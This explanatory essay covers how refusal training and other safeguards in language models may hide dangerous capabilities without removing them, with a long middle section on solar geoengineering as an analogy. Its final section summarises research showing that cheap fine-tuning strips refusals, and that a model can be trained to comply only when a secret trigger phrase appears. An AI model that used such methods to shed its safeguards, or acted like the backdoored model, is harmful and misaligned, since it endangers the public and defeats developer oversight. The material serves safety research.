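# Safety training that masks rather than removes dangerous model capabilities

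## How a dangerous capability can be hidden or absent

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. The training that lets a model explain an infectious disease to a student may also let it help someone spread one. Developers try to prevent that misuse mainly by training models to decline harmful requests and by putting filters around them. When a model declines, it may lack the requested knowledge, or it may have it but not provide it, and a user who sees only the refusal cannot tell which. The difference shows when someone removes the safeguards, so it affects whether a developer can safely release the model.

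### How developers make a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science of general-purpose AI, divides model development into stages. Developers first collect and clean an immense amount of text, much of it from the internet. They then pretrain a neural network, a web of simple connected units, to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in that text. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections. These strengths, called weights, make up the model, and anyone with a copy of them can run and change it. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives a model most of its knowledge.

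Developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, describe pretraining as giving models capabilities more or less indiscriminately. If the training text contains enough virology papers that knowing virology helps the model predict them, the model learns virology, including the parts its developers would rather it did not know.

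Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue text but is a poor assistant. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a far smaller set of examples. They may give it good answers to imitate, or have people rate its answers and reward the kind that people rate highly. Refusal training is the same kind of fine-tuning, with a polite refusal as the good answer to a harmful request. Because this training targets the model's replies, a model can learn to refuse while retaining everything it learned in pretraining, and the procedure doesn't check whether this has happened.

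### Capability and compliance

A model's capability is what it can do when someone makes it try, whether or not it normally does so. Its compliance rate is the share of harmful requests it answers instead of refusing. A model can be high on one and low on the other. A large model may refuse every question about nerve agents even though it could answer most of them correctly. A small, weak model may answer every question and get nearly all of them wrong.

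A safeguard masks a dangerous capability if it makes the model comply less often with harmful requests but leaves the capability intact. Removal is a stronger result, in which the model can no longer perform the dangerous task and restoring the ability takes about as much effort as teaching it from scratch.

Ordinary testing does not distinguish well between a hidden capability and an absent one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that fine-tuning sometimes elicits a capability the model already had and sometimes teaches a new one, and that the model's test performance beforehand can be identical in both cases. The difference matters because people with few resources may be able to elicit a latent capability with little data and computing, whereas teaching a new one is a higher and more predictable barrier.

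### Where each safeguard acts

Developers can intervene at several points, from choosing the training text to setting customers' terms for using the finished product. The table lists the main safeguards in the order developers apply them.

| Safeguard | What developers do | What it acts on | What happens once a user holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Take dangerous material out of the text before pretraining | Capability | It persists; the user has to supply the missing training |
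| Unlearning | Train a finished model to lose particular knowledge | Capability, at least in intention | It persists at first; further training can reverse it |
| Refusal training | Train the model to decline | Behaviour | It persists at first; the user can train or edit it away |
| Classifiers | Run separate models that screen requests and answers | Surroundings | The user simply does not run them |
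| Access rules | Check customers, watch for misuse, close accounts | Surroundings | The developer has no means of enforcing them |

Safeguards outside a model's weights depend on the developer controlling how the model is run. Classifiers can do a lot to protect a model that stays on its developer's servers, where every request has to pass through them. For an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such filters trivial to disable. Access rules fail for the same reason, as does withdrawing the model as a last resort. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version, which no developer can do to copies on other people's machines.

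Building a safeguard into the weights is not enough, however, because the user can change the weights too. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and conclude that developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning burdensome enough. This applies to both data filtering and refusal training, but they differ in how much work the user has to do, and undoing refusal training can take very little.

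Closed models are not completely safe. A jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, does not require access to the weights. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model through an online interface without giving them the weights, and researchers have broken safeguards this way too.

### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, turned the distinction between capability and compliance into a number. They wanted to measure a model's capacity to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests, which they call its effective dangerous capabilities. The direct method would be to ask realistic weapons questions and mark the replies against an expert's answers. They knew of no such benchmark, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. So they multiply two stand-ins:

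$$E = A \times C$$

Here $A$ is accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless in themselves but draw on knowledge close to the dangerous kind. $C$ is the compliance rate on a separate set of openly harmful requests, 1,111 in all, with a language model judging whether each reply complied. The safety gap is the difference in $E$ between the model without its safeguards and the same model with them:

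$$\text{gap} = A_{\text{without}}\,C_{\text{without}} - A_{\text{with}}\,C_{\text{with}}$$

A refusal could distort the accuracy figure by making a knowledgeable model look ignorant. To avoid this, Dombrowski and colleagues compare the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D as the first token of its reply, and count the most probable letter as its answer. This gives them an answer even when the model's most likely reply is a refusal.

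Suppose a model answers 70% of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 5% of harmful requests. Its score is 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. Someone then removes the refusal training, and compliance rises to 95% while accuracy stays at 70%. The score becomes 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665, and the gap is 0.63. The gap comes entirely from compliance, because the model had the knowledge all along and first scored low only because it refused most harmful requests.

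Now take a second invented model that knows almost nothing of the subject and scores 27%. With the same two compliance rates its gap is 0.27 × 0.90 = 0.243, more than a third of the knowledgeable model's. That is absurd, because each question has four options and blind guessing already gives 25%. The remedy is to subtract chance and rescale, so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1:

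$$A' = \frac{A - 0.25}{1 - 0.25}$$

Correcting for guessing lowers the ignorant model's accuracy to about 0.027 and its gap to 0.024. The knowledgeable model's accuracy becomes 0.60 and its gap 0.54, so the ratio between the gaps rises from less than three to more than twenty. Even the gap of 0.024 may not be real, since a score two points above chance on a 200-question test could easily be luck. Dombrowski and colleagues multiply by the raw accuracy. This matters little for models that score well above chance, as theirs did, but it would badly mislead anyone who used the formula to judge whether filtering or unlearning had worked.

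They call the product only a proxy, and note that it will be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones in the test. Multiplying two averages has a further weakness, because a model that complied only where it had nothing useful to offer would get the same score as one that complied only where it was expert.

The gap also depends on how hard the tester tried. A model can score near chance after one attempt to strip its safeguards and much better after another, so a small gap may mean that the capability is absent or that the attempt was too weak to reveal it.

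### The cost of bringing a capability back

A better test compares the data, computing and skill needed to restore the capability with what is needed to teach it to a model that never had it. The capability was hidden if restoring it takes a tiny fraction of the effort of teaching it, and absent for a would-be attacker's purposes if the two take about the same effort.

The idea of testing deletion by how quickly a model relearns is older than the current concern about weapons. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey of methods for deleting data from trained models, lists "relearn time", the number of passes through the deleted data that a model needs to regain its old accuracy. It also describes the Anamnesis Index, which compares this time with that of a model retrained without the data. A value near 1 indicates successful deletion, and a value far below 1 suggests that information remains.

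Whether a model has unlearned something then depends on which model it is compared with. For a set of documents, the comparison is clearly with the model that the same training would have produced without them. *Position* (2026), a position paper on the overuse of the word "unlearning", concludes that if those documents contributed to a wider ability, true unlearning must also remove whatever the retrained model would lack. A method designed to keep such an ability may be useful, but it is suppression or editing. The standard is less clear for broad skills. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) gives the example of edge detection in images, which may arise from so many training examples that there is no natural set to leave out. General planning and coding skills probably have the same problem.

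Donoway and colleagues offer a way to count the cost in bits. Before the model trains on each new example, record how badly it predicts the answer. Subtract how badly the finished model predicts fresh examples on average, and add up the differences:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\,\ell_i - L_{\text{final}}\,\right]$$

This total, called the excess description length, measures how much predictive information the model absorbed from its training. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two models start by guessing among four options, a loss of 2 bits per question, and both end at 0.2 bits. One drops abruptly to 0.2 bits after 20 examples and has absorbed about 36 bits, while the other needs 5,000 examples to make the same drop and has absorbed about 9,000 bits. Both models have the same scores before and after training, but most people would say that only the slower one was taught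 much.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compared models that had learned to decline certain questions with models that had gone through unlearning. After further training on text with a similar sentence structure, the models that declined recovered almost all of the target information within a few steps. The unlearned models also recovered some of it, but consistently less.

In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained small models on chess games written as text. For some models, they switched off the learning signal whenever the player to move was in check, about 7% of positions, so these models never trained on getting out of check. They compared them with models that had learned the skill and then lost it, either because the signal was later switched off or through unlearning. Starting from the same level of performance,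 the never-taught models needed 5 to 20 times more tokens to reach the target than the models that had lost the skill. One group of unlearned models recovered the skill within 12 steps of ordinary training that still excluded replies to check, putting 81–91% of the relevant probability on legal escapes, while the never-taught models barely improved.

The division between hidden and absent capabilities is not sharp, because the never-taught models needed little training too. They learned with less than 1% of the tokens that a same-size model needs when it starts from random weights, or 3.1–7.5% counting a warm-up phase that contained none of the missing lessons. To find out why, Marosi and Antal taught the same models a scrambled rule that was equally hard to learn from scratch. This took 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens as the real rule, so the models had evidently worked out much of how to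 escape check by learning the rest of chess.

The amount of training needed to add a missing capability can fall as a model's training progresses. Marosi and Antal withheld the capitals of countries from two 7-billion-parameter models trained on web text, then reintroduced them at different points in training. Neither model reached the target level when the lessons returned early. At successively later points, one needed 15%, 11% and 1.8% of the tokens required from scratch, and the other followed a similar pattern. These skills are harmless, and knowledge of how to make a weapon may be harder to infer from related material than a rule of chess. But the mechanism is general, and it implies that a capability that takes a lot of training to add to this year's model may take less to add to a better one.

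Hidden and absent are therefore the ends of a scale. A knowledgeable model trained to refuse is close to the hidden end. A model that never saw the material is further toward the absent end, and how far depends on how much related material it saw and how good it has become in general. Tokens and bits also don't measure skill, the third thing needed to obtain the capability. One person with the skill to strip a model's safeguards can publish the result, and everyone else then only has to download it. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

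A test score is a poor guide to where a model lies on this scale. Marosi and Antal took 207 training runs whose starting models all scored near the bottom on the withheld skill, and tried to predict which model in any pair would need less training to learn it. Predictions based on the starting score were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. They were right 85% of the time when based on a measure of how well a fully taught model would do at the same stage of general progress.

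## Solar geoengineering as a case of masking

Solar geoengineering is a proposal to cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. Nobody has yet tried it at scale. It would lower temperatures without removing the greenhouse gases that cause the warming, and both supporters and opponents describe it as a mask. They disagree about how likely a sudden failure is, how much harm it would do, and whether having the mask would lead people to cut emissions less.

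### How the mask works

Greenhouse gases warm the planet by slowing the escape of heat. Reflecting about 0.5% to 1% of incoming sunlight would temporarily and imperfectly offset some of the effects of these gases, according to Legal Planet's *Arguments over Solar Geoengineering Research* (2021). The most studied method is spraying tiny reflective particles from high-flying jets into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. Large volcanic eruptions do something similar and cool the planet for a while.

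Parker and Irvine's *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* reports, based on studies of volcanic eruptions, that the amount of particles left in the air falls by nearly two-thirds each year. Carbon dioxide, the main greenhouse gas, stays in the atmosphere for thousands of years. Someone therefore has to keep replacing the particles until the carbon dioxide is gone, whether it leaves the air naturally or people remove it.

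If emissions continue, the mask also has to grow. *Rapid and extensive warming following cessation of solar radiation management* (McCusker, Armour and colleagues, 2014) simulated a world with very high emissions in which spraying starts in 2035. Over three years, the spraying builds up a layer containing 8 million tonnes of sulphur, enough to return temperatures to roughly late-twentieth-century levels. After that, the layer has to grow by 0.67 million tonnes a year to hold them steady. By 2060 it contains nearly three times as much sulphur as in 2038, although a person living under it would notice little change in temperature.

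Air pollution already masks some warming by accident, on a smaller scale. Burning fossil fuels releases carbon dioxide, but also particles that reflect sunlight. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *Parasol Lost* (2026) puts today's warming at 1.4 °C above pre-industrial levels and estimates that it would be around 0.5 °C higher without this pollution.

### What happens if the spraying stops

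If the spraying stopped suddenly, the hidden warming would return quickly, an effect known as termination shock. Four climate scientists, including Raymond Pierrehumbert and Michael Mann, warned in *The Guardian* in June 2026 that geoengineering, once begun, would have to continue without interruption for a century or more (reported in CleanTechnica's *Termination Shock*, 2026).

McCusker and colleagues simulated such a stop by removing all the added particles in 2060, after 25 years of spraying. The world warmed by nearly 4 °C in the next 30 years, compared with less than 2 °C over the same period without geoengineering. Over the first 20 years the warming averaged 1.16 °C per decade, about six times the rate observed since 1975. The stop made the warming faster, but temperatures headed for roughly the level they would have reached without any spraying.

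McCusker and colleagues then used a simpler model to find out what determines how fast the climate warms after spraying stops, varying the level of emissions, the year of the stop and the climate's sensitivity to greenhouse gases. With high emissions, stopping after 20 years of spraying produced warming of 0.2–0.6 °C per decade over the following two decades, about the same as with no geoengineering. Stopping after 80 years produced 0.6–2 °C per decade. With strong emission cuts, the rate stayed below about 0.4 °C per decade regardless of when spraying stopped, even if the climate was very sensitive. The rate depends mainly on how much greenhouse warming the stop uncovers, which in turn depends on how much gas has built up and how long the particles have been masking its effect. They conclude that geoengineering is most useful under the same conditions that make it most dangerous.

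It matters how quickly the hidden warming returns. Suppose, as an invented example, that the particles hide 1 °C of warming. If it all returns over 10 years, the world warms by an extra 1 °C per decade, on top of any warming from new emissions. If it returns over 50 years, the extra warming is 0.2 °C per decade, about the rate at which the world has warmed since 1975. The total is the same, but farmers, city planners and forests have five times as long to adjust.

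A study published in *Nature Ecology & Evolution* in January 2018 examined how suddenly stopping solar geoengineering would affect wildlife. MIT Technology Review's *Here's the reason we'd never halt a geoengineering project midway through* (2018) reported that temperatures in many areas would rise two to four times faster than historical averages. The study's lead author, Christopher Trisos, wrote in the Forum for Climate Engineering Assessment's *Geoengineering and Biodiversity* that it found species would have to move almost three times as fast as under ordinary warming to stay in the climate they are used to, and that this pace would probably drive many of them extinct. Trisos added that the study did not show all solar geoengineering to be bad for biodiversity, since cooling could help some ecosystems threatened by heat.

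### Why a shock might be avoidable

These simulations show what an abrupt and permanent stop would do but not how likely one is, which Parker and Irvine examined in 2018. They define a termination shock as a rapid and substantial rise in global temperature after the spraying stops, and argue that it can happen only if the spraying was masking a large amount of warming, stops suddenly, and does not resume for many months or longer.

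They derive a rough limit for a safe mask. After a sudden change in heating, about half of the eventual temperature change happens within a decade. If the world can tolerate an extra 0.2 °C in a decade, a figure they take from earlier work, the largest mask that could vanish overnight without a shock is

$$\frac{0.2\ \text{°C}}{0.5} = 0.4\ \text{°C}$$

Parker and Irvine call this tentative, because there is no agreed threshold for a dangerous rate of warming. With the same tolerance of 0.2 °C of warming per decade, operators of a larger programme could phase out the particles over 50 years for each degree of cooling. Parker and Irvine therefore reject the common claim that geoengineering cannot be stopped once it has started, though withdrawing 2 °C of cooling would take a century.

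Operators would also have some time to restart after a sudden stop. About 92% of the particles would still be in place after a month, and it would take over eight months for the amount to fall by half. The oceans and land delay the warming further, with only about a quarter of the eventual warming arriving within a year of a change in heating. If the particles had been masking 2 °C of warming, about 63% of them would be gone a year after the stop, and less than 2 × 0.63 × 0.25, or about 0.3 °C, of that warming would have appeared. Another proposal, brightening clouds over the sea with fine salt spray, would leave operators only weeks to restart, because rain washes the salt out within days.

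Restarting requires equipment, and Parker and Irvine think several countries could afford to keep some in reserve. They assume a very large programme would cost about $50 billion to set up and $12.5 billion a year to run. They calculate that world output would have to fall by over 90% before the running costs exceeded 1% of the 20 largest economies' remaining output. By comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21%. If aircraft and bases were spread around the world, a terrorist attack or regional disaster would be unlikely to disable them all for long. A nuclear war or extreme pandemic might, and the sudden warming that followed would make the catastrophe worse.

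A government could also choose to stop, but this would cause a shock only if it stopped suddenly rather than gradually and could prevent every other capable country from taking over. The climate scientist Ken Caldeira told MIT Technology Review that when stopping something would cause a catastrophe, people usually see that as a reason to continue. Phil Williamson of the University of East Anglia was less confident, because political decisions are inconsistent over time and change with governments.

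Parker and Irvine acknowledge that this security has a drawback. If no country can stop the programme alone, a country harmed by it can't either, and the poorest countries would have the least say. They also point out that a reliable system might not be built even if it is possible. New Orleans had inadequate flood defences when Hurricane Katrina struck, and the Fukushima nuclear plant had inadequate protection against a tsunami.

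### The politics of keeping it going

McKinnon, in *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique*, argues that these safeguards depend on a far too optimistic view of politics. Parker and Irvine call their policies "relatively simple", but McKinnon replies that the policies would require states and private companies to trust one another for decades or even centuries. Spreading the system around the world may not help. If one country makes the aircraft, another the nozzles and a third the particles, losing any of the three could halt the programme.

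The backup equipment might increase the danger. A state that could take over the cooling would have enormous power over the others, so rivals would want the same ability, and McKinnon foresees an arms race. Each competitor would then have a reason to sabotage the existing system and replace it with its own. A saboteur who succeeded and started spraying at once would prevent a shock, which weakens this objection. But the attacks could continue, with each new operator becoming the next target, until nobody could restart in time.

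McKinnon claims only that nobody can rule this future out, not that it is the most likely one. Governments have had overwhelming reasons to cut emissions for decades and have not done enough, so they may also fail to maintain the particles despite a strong reason to do so. McKinnon concludes that planning should start from the worst cases, because the possible losses are huge, the mechanism is well understood, and the people who would suffer are not the ones deciding. Parker and Irvine think worst cases alone cannot guide policy. Both sides accept that likelihood matters, but they disagree about what to assume when nobody can estimate it.

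### Putting a price on speed

Estrada, Bastien-Olvera and colleagues (2026), in *Economic assessment of SRM under socio-political and geophysical tipping dynamics*, avoid having to estimate the likelihood. They try a wide range of failure probabilities and calculate which ones would make geoengineering worse than going without it. Earlier economic studies had mostly priced damage by the amount of warming. Theirs adds a risk of catastrophe that depends on how fast the warming arrives:

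$$D = \alpha_1 T^2 + \omega\,\alpha_2 T^4, \qquad \omega = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2(\delta-8)}}$$

Here $D$ is the percentage of world output lost, $T$ is the warming so far, $\omega$ is the probability of catastrophic damage, and $\delta$ is the yearly rate of warming divided by 0.015 °C, a rate they assume to be safe. They set the constants so that at 3 °C the first term reduces output by 3.6%, and the second by another 25% if catastrophe is certain. Once $\omega$ has risen, it does not fall for the rest of the century.

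In the earlier example, the probability of catastrophe rises sharply with the rate of warming. If the hidden 1 °C returns over 10 years, the yearly rate is 0.1 °C, $\delta$ is 6.7 and the probability is about 6%. Ordinary warming of another 0.02 °C a year raises $\delta$ to 8 and the probability to 50%. If the hidden 1 °C returns over 50 years instead, with the same ordinary warming, the probability is about 1 in 40,000. Estrada and colleagues chose this curve because it seemed plausible, not from observations of such a catastrophe, and they describe their numbers as illustrative.

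Even a small yearly risk of failure adds up. If $p$ is the chance in any year that the programme stops abruptly and for good, the chance of this happening within a century is

$$1-(1-p)^{100}$$

This comes to about 10% for $p$ = 0.1%, 39% for 0.5% and 63% for 1%. Estrada and colleagues find that, in a world that never cuts its emissions, geoengineering is worth having only if $p$ is below about 0.5%, assuming the hidden warming would return quickly. If the return could be spread over 20 years, the tolerable risk rises to 4.5%. The worst outcomes come from yearly risks between about 0.5% and 4%. A riskier programme tends to fail early, before much hidden warming has built up, and a safer one may never fail, but one in between is likely to fail after a great deal has built up.

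They also tested fixed amounts of cooling against many combinations of failure risk and speed of return. With emission cuts starting in 2030, a mask of 0.3 °C made matters worse in 9.7% of the combinations, and a mask of 2 °C did so in 59.4%. Without cuts, the shares were 25.7% and 95.9%. These percentages depend on the ranges chosen for the test, so they are useful for comparing policies but are not probabilities of disaster. In Luhn's *Termination shock could make the cost of climate damage even higher*, Gernot Wagner of Columbia University concluded from the study that geoengineering is "riskier than it looks at first glance". He still wanted more research, because emissions and climate damage keep increasing.

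The study does not refute Parker and Irvine, because it counts only permanent failures and does not model restarts. If their safeguards worked, $p$ might be far below 0.5%. Estrada and colleagues doubt it would be that low. They expect governments to turn to geoengineering only after failing to cooperate on emissions, and think such governments would struggle to run a programme safely for a century.

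### Moral hazard and crowding out

A mask that never fails could still do harm if it led people to neglect the cause of the problem. Opponents of geoengineering raise this worry even about small experiments that pose no physical danger. Conversable Economist's *Is Geoengineering Research Objectionable* (2021) sets out their argument that if research leads people to expect a cheap and easy fix in a few years, they will be less willing to support emission cuts now.

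This is called moral hazard, a term from insurance for people's weaker incentive to avoid a risk when something protects them from its consequences. Wagner and Merk (2019), in *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, call the term a misnomer here. They see a simpler process, "crowding out", in which having one response to a problem reduces the use of another. They consider this effect clearly real and expect vested interests to use geoengineering as another excuse for inaction, but they deny that this is a reason to avoid research.

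Wagner and Zizzamia (2021), in *Green Moral Hazards*, distinguish moral hazard from risk compensation by who provides the protection and who takes the risk. In moral hazard, an insurer or government protects someone else, who then behaves less carefully. If the same person adopts the protection and takes the extra risk, "risk compensation" is a better term. They admit that public policy blurs the line, since a government can provide the protection while many other people decide how much to emit.

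Whether the objection is called crowding out or moral hazard affects how serious it is. Crowding out can be sensible, as when a household insulates its roof and then buys less heating fuel. The climate case is more troubling and resembles moral hazard, because the people who save money by emitting more today are mostly not the future generations who will have to maintain the particles or live through a shock.

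Whether the effect occurs is partly an empirical question. Bodansky and Parker (2021), in *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, reviewed the experimental evidence and two episodes in which the effect might have appeared: the history of experiments on adding iron to the ocean, which encourages the growth of plankton that take up carbon, and British climate policy in the 2010s. They concluded that the fear had been reasonable ten years earlier but that events had not confirmed it. They consider too little research the greater hazard, because the world might one day need geoengineering to avert catastrophe and not know whether it works.

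Expecting others to slacken in cutting emissions may be harmful in itself. Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022) had people play an experimental geoengineering game and found that, in the words of their title, "anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation". But such experiments observe individuals, so they are weaker evidence about governments or oil companies with money at stake. Bodansky and Parker's two episodes have a similar limit, because research that has not produced a working mask may tempt people less than cooling they can already feel.

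*The case for delaying solar geoengineering research* reaches the opposite conclusion about research. It argues that the political obstacles will take at least 50 years to overcome, so waiting a few decades would do little harm. Research, on the other hand, could weaken emission cuts and might uncover dangerous ways of manipulating the weather. This argument depends heavily on the 50-year forecast. If a government in difficulty might start spraying sooner, delay would leave everyone less prepared.

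Wagner and Zizzamia think solar geoengineering could even have the opposite effect, because the prospect of anything as drastic as dimming the sun might alarm people into taking climate change more seriously. They call this an "inverse moral hazard" and advise opponents of the technology to encourage it.

### Buying time

Most supporters of geoengineering research want it in addition to emission cuts, as a stopgap that would limit the damage while the world builds clean energy and learns to take carbon dioxide out of the air. The argument dates back to at least 1966, when the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who popularised the idea of the "technological fix", said that such a fix can at best buy time, as Wagner and Zizzamia recount. Weinberg also warned that fixes tend to be incomplete and to replace one social problem with another.

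The value of the time solar geoengineering provides depends on what people do with it. Estrada and colleagues modelled the use of particles to hold warming to a moderate path from 2020, and varied when serious emission cuts begin.

| Emission cuts begin | Warming left to hide in 2100 |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.39 °C |
| 2040 | 1.05 °C |
| 2050 | 1.6 °C |
| Never | 2.13 °C |

Only the first figure is below the 0.4 °C that Parker and Irvine suggest as a safe limit. A ten-year delay after 2030 more than doubles the warming that remains to be masked, and withdrawing the larger mask at the pace they recommend would take over 50 years.

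*Solar geoengineering, delay, and addiction* (Clark, 2025) examines the buying-time argument through a popular comparison with painkillers. Someone who has injured their back by lifting heavy loads at work should stop lifting and see a physiotherapist. Recovery takes a while, and it is reasonable to take a painkiller in the meantime, even though it won't heal the back. By the same reasoning, people who already face decades of warming from past emissions could use geoengineering to suffer less of it.

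If the patient takes the pills to keep lifting, however, the injury gets worse and the dose has to rise. Clark argues that common arguments for geoengineering implicitly support something similar. Suppose that society should prefer cheaper policies, and that changing the energy system slowly costs less than changing it quickly if something prevents the extra warming. A safe mask would prevent that warming, so the cheapest policy is to use the mask and emit more.

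Economic models used to compare climate policies lead to the same conclusion. Clark calculates from a 2018 study by Heutel and colleagues that adding geoengineering to such a model allows about 600 billion tonnes of extra carbon dioxide, roughly 15 years of emissions at today's rate. Yet nearly everyone in the debate says that geoengineering must not delay emission cuts. Clark argues that they mean different things by "delay". To an economist, it may mean cutting emissions more slowly than in the cheapest plan that includes geoengineering. Most other people probably mean cutting them more slowly than would be right if geoengineering did not exist. The slower cuts in the model are a delay only in the second sense.

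Clark accepts that slower emissions cuts could bring real benefits, including to poor people, but objects to what they impose on later generations, who would have to remove the additional carbon dioxide and keep spraying until they had finished. Using machines to remove 30 billion tonnes a year from the air, an upper-end figure in some models, would take more than half as much energy as the world uses today. Clark compares this to addiction, in which the need to avoid withdrawal crowds out everything else in a person's life. On this view, a treatment's failure to address the cause counts against it when people use the treatment to put off the cure, the problem grows as a result, and someone else has to deal with it.

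Masking a small amount of warming while cutting emissions rapidly could still do more good than harm, and Clark does not argue against every use of geoengineering.

### Five questions to ask of a mask

The climate debate yields five questions for judging any measure that hides a harm without removing its source.

1. **Does the hidden stock grow?** If it stays the same size, a failure next year is no worse than one today. If it grows, each year of apparent success raises the cost of failure.
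2. **Who maintains the mask?** The answer should cover the whole period for which the source will last, and include people who had no part in the decision to start.
3. **How fast can it fail?** The useful comparison is with the time that people need to adapt to the harm once it is exposed.
4. **Can anyone restore it?** They would need the equipment, the authority and enough time before serious damage begins.
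5. **Does it weaken work on the cause?** Answering this requires an estimate of how much of that work people would have done without the mask, and how much they ought to have done.

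## Fine-tuning that undoes refusal training

Refusal training fails quickly when someone trains the model further. Researchers first showed this in 2023, on models far weaker than today's. Later work has explained why so little further training is needed, measured how much capability this training exposes, and found a case in which refusals survived.

### The 2023 experiments

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models on harmful requests paired with answers that complied. One was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI kept on its own servers but let customers fine-tune with their own data. The other was the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. The researchers then gave both models 330 different harmful requests and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the model had done exactly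 what the user asked.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored a 5 on 1.8% of the requests. After training on ten examples, which cost less than 20 cents, it scored a 5 on 88.8%. Llama 2 went from 0.3% to 50% after ten examples and to about 80% after fifty. Both models remained competent at harmless tasks and did slightly better on some.

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, fine-tuned the largest Llama 2 chat model, with 70 billion parameters, to undo its refusal training. They spent under $200, including generating the training data and renting a single graphics chip, and kept the data private to prevent copying. The original model refused 95% of 783 harmful requests, and the fine-tuned model refused 0.6%. Fine-tuning changed the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, from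 62% to 63%, and its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 82% to 83%.

The low cost is partly due to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning technique that leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small addition to them. If a layer of the model multiplies its input $x$ by a grid of weights $W$, the adapted layer computes

$$h = Wx + BAx$$

where $A$ and $B$ are two thin grids and only they change. To take invented sizes, a $W$ with 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns holds 64 million numbers, while an $A$ and a $B$ that are each 8,000 by 10 hold 160,000 between them. An addition this small has little room for new expertise, so most of what the fine-tuned model knows must already have been in $W$.

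Qi and colleagues also found that customers could weaken refusals by accident when fine-tuning models on popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers. Fine-tuning on one collection raised the share of harmful requests whose answers got the worst score from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2.

A company that runs the fine-tuning itself can limit the damage. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 examples of good refusals into 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo complied fully with 23% of harmful requests instead of 91.8%. That is still well above the 1.8% before fine-tuning. Someone who holds the weights also can't be forced to add such examples. Testing the finished model is not fully reliable either. Qi and colleagues trained a version that complied fully with only 4.2% of harmful requests in an ordinary test, but with 63.3% when the requests contained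 a secret phrase.

### Why so little training is enough

Developers use thousands or millions of examples to train a model to be safe, but fine-tuning it on just ten can undo that training. One explanation is that the safety training changed very little inside the model.

This is hard to check in a commercial model, because nobody has a full list of what it can do. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, therefore used small models whose abilities they had chosen. In one experiment, they trained a model to count how often a given letter, almost always *a*, appears in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count *b* instead, on strings that each contained one more *b* than *a*. The model could get the right answer either by learning to count *b* or by still counting *a* and adding one.

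The model mostly took the shortcut and answered poorly on strings where the pattern did not hold. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. If $f$ is the original ability to count the letter *a* and $g$ is the wrapper that adds one, the fine-tuned model computes $g(f(x))$. The model still has $f$, even though its outputs make it look as if it has swapped one skill for another.

They confirmed this in several ways. A simple readout of the model's internal activity still recovered the number of *a*'s. After gentle fine-tuning, deleting 5 to 15 of the network's neurons restored the ability to count *a* and made the model worse at its new task. Retraining also restored the ability in about 3,000 steps, a modest advantage over the 4,500 needed by a model that had learned to count only *b*. When the original training had included plenty of practice with both letters, 100 to 1,000 steps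 were enough.

Counting letters is very different from refusing to help with a weapon. Their experiment with models that write short children's stories is a closer parallel. They trained the models to write stories with features such as a plot twist, fine-tuned them to stop using twists, and then trained them to use twists again. For comparison, they also taught twists to a model that had not been trained on any.

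| Share of stories with a twist | At the start | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed, gentler training | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Twists suppressed, stronger training | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Never saw a twist | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

All three models looked equally incapable at the start, but the two that had once written twists recovered faster. Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests each is based on very few stories. Four other suppressed models started higher, at 31% to 69%, so fine-tuning had not hidden the ability well in them. Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning does not always leave the original ability alone, since stronger training on strings without the shortcut changed how one of their counting models worked.

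Refusal also depends heavily on how a reply begins. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Qi and other researchers, which found that refusal training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a reply that starts with an apology tends to continue as a refusal. If the reply starts by agreeing, the model tends to go on to give the requested answer, because refusal training has done little to change the later tokens.

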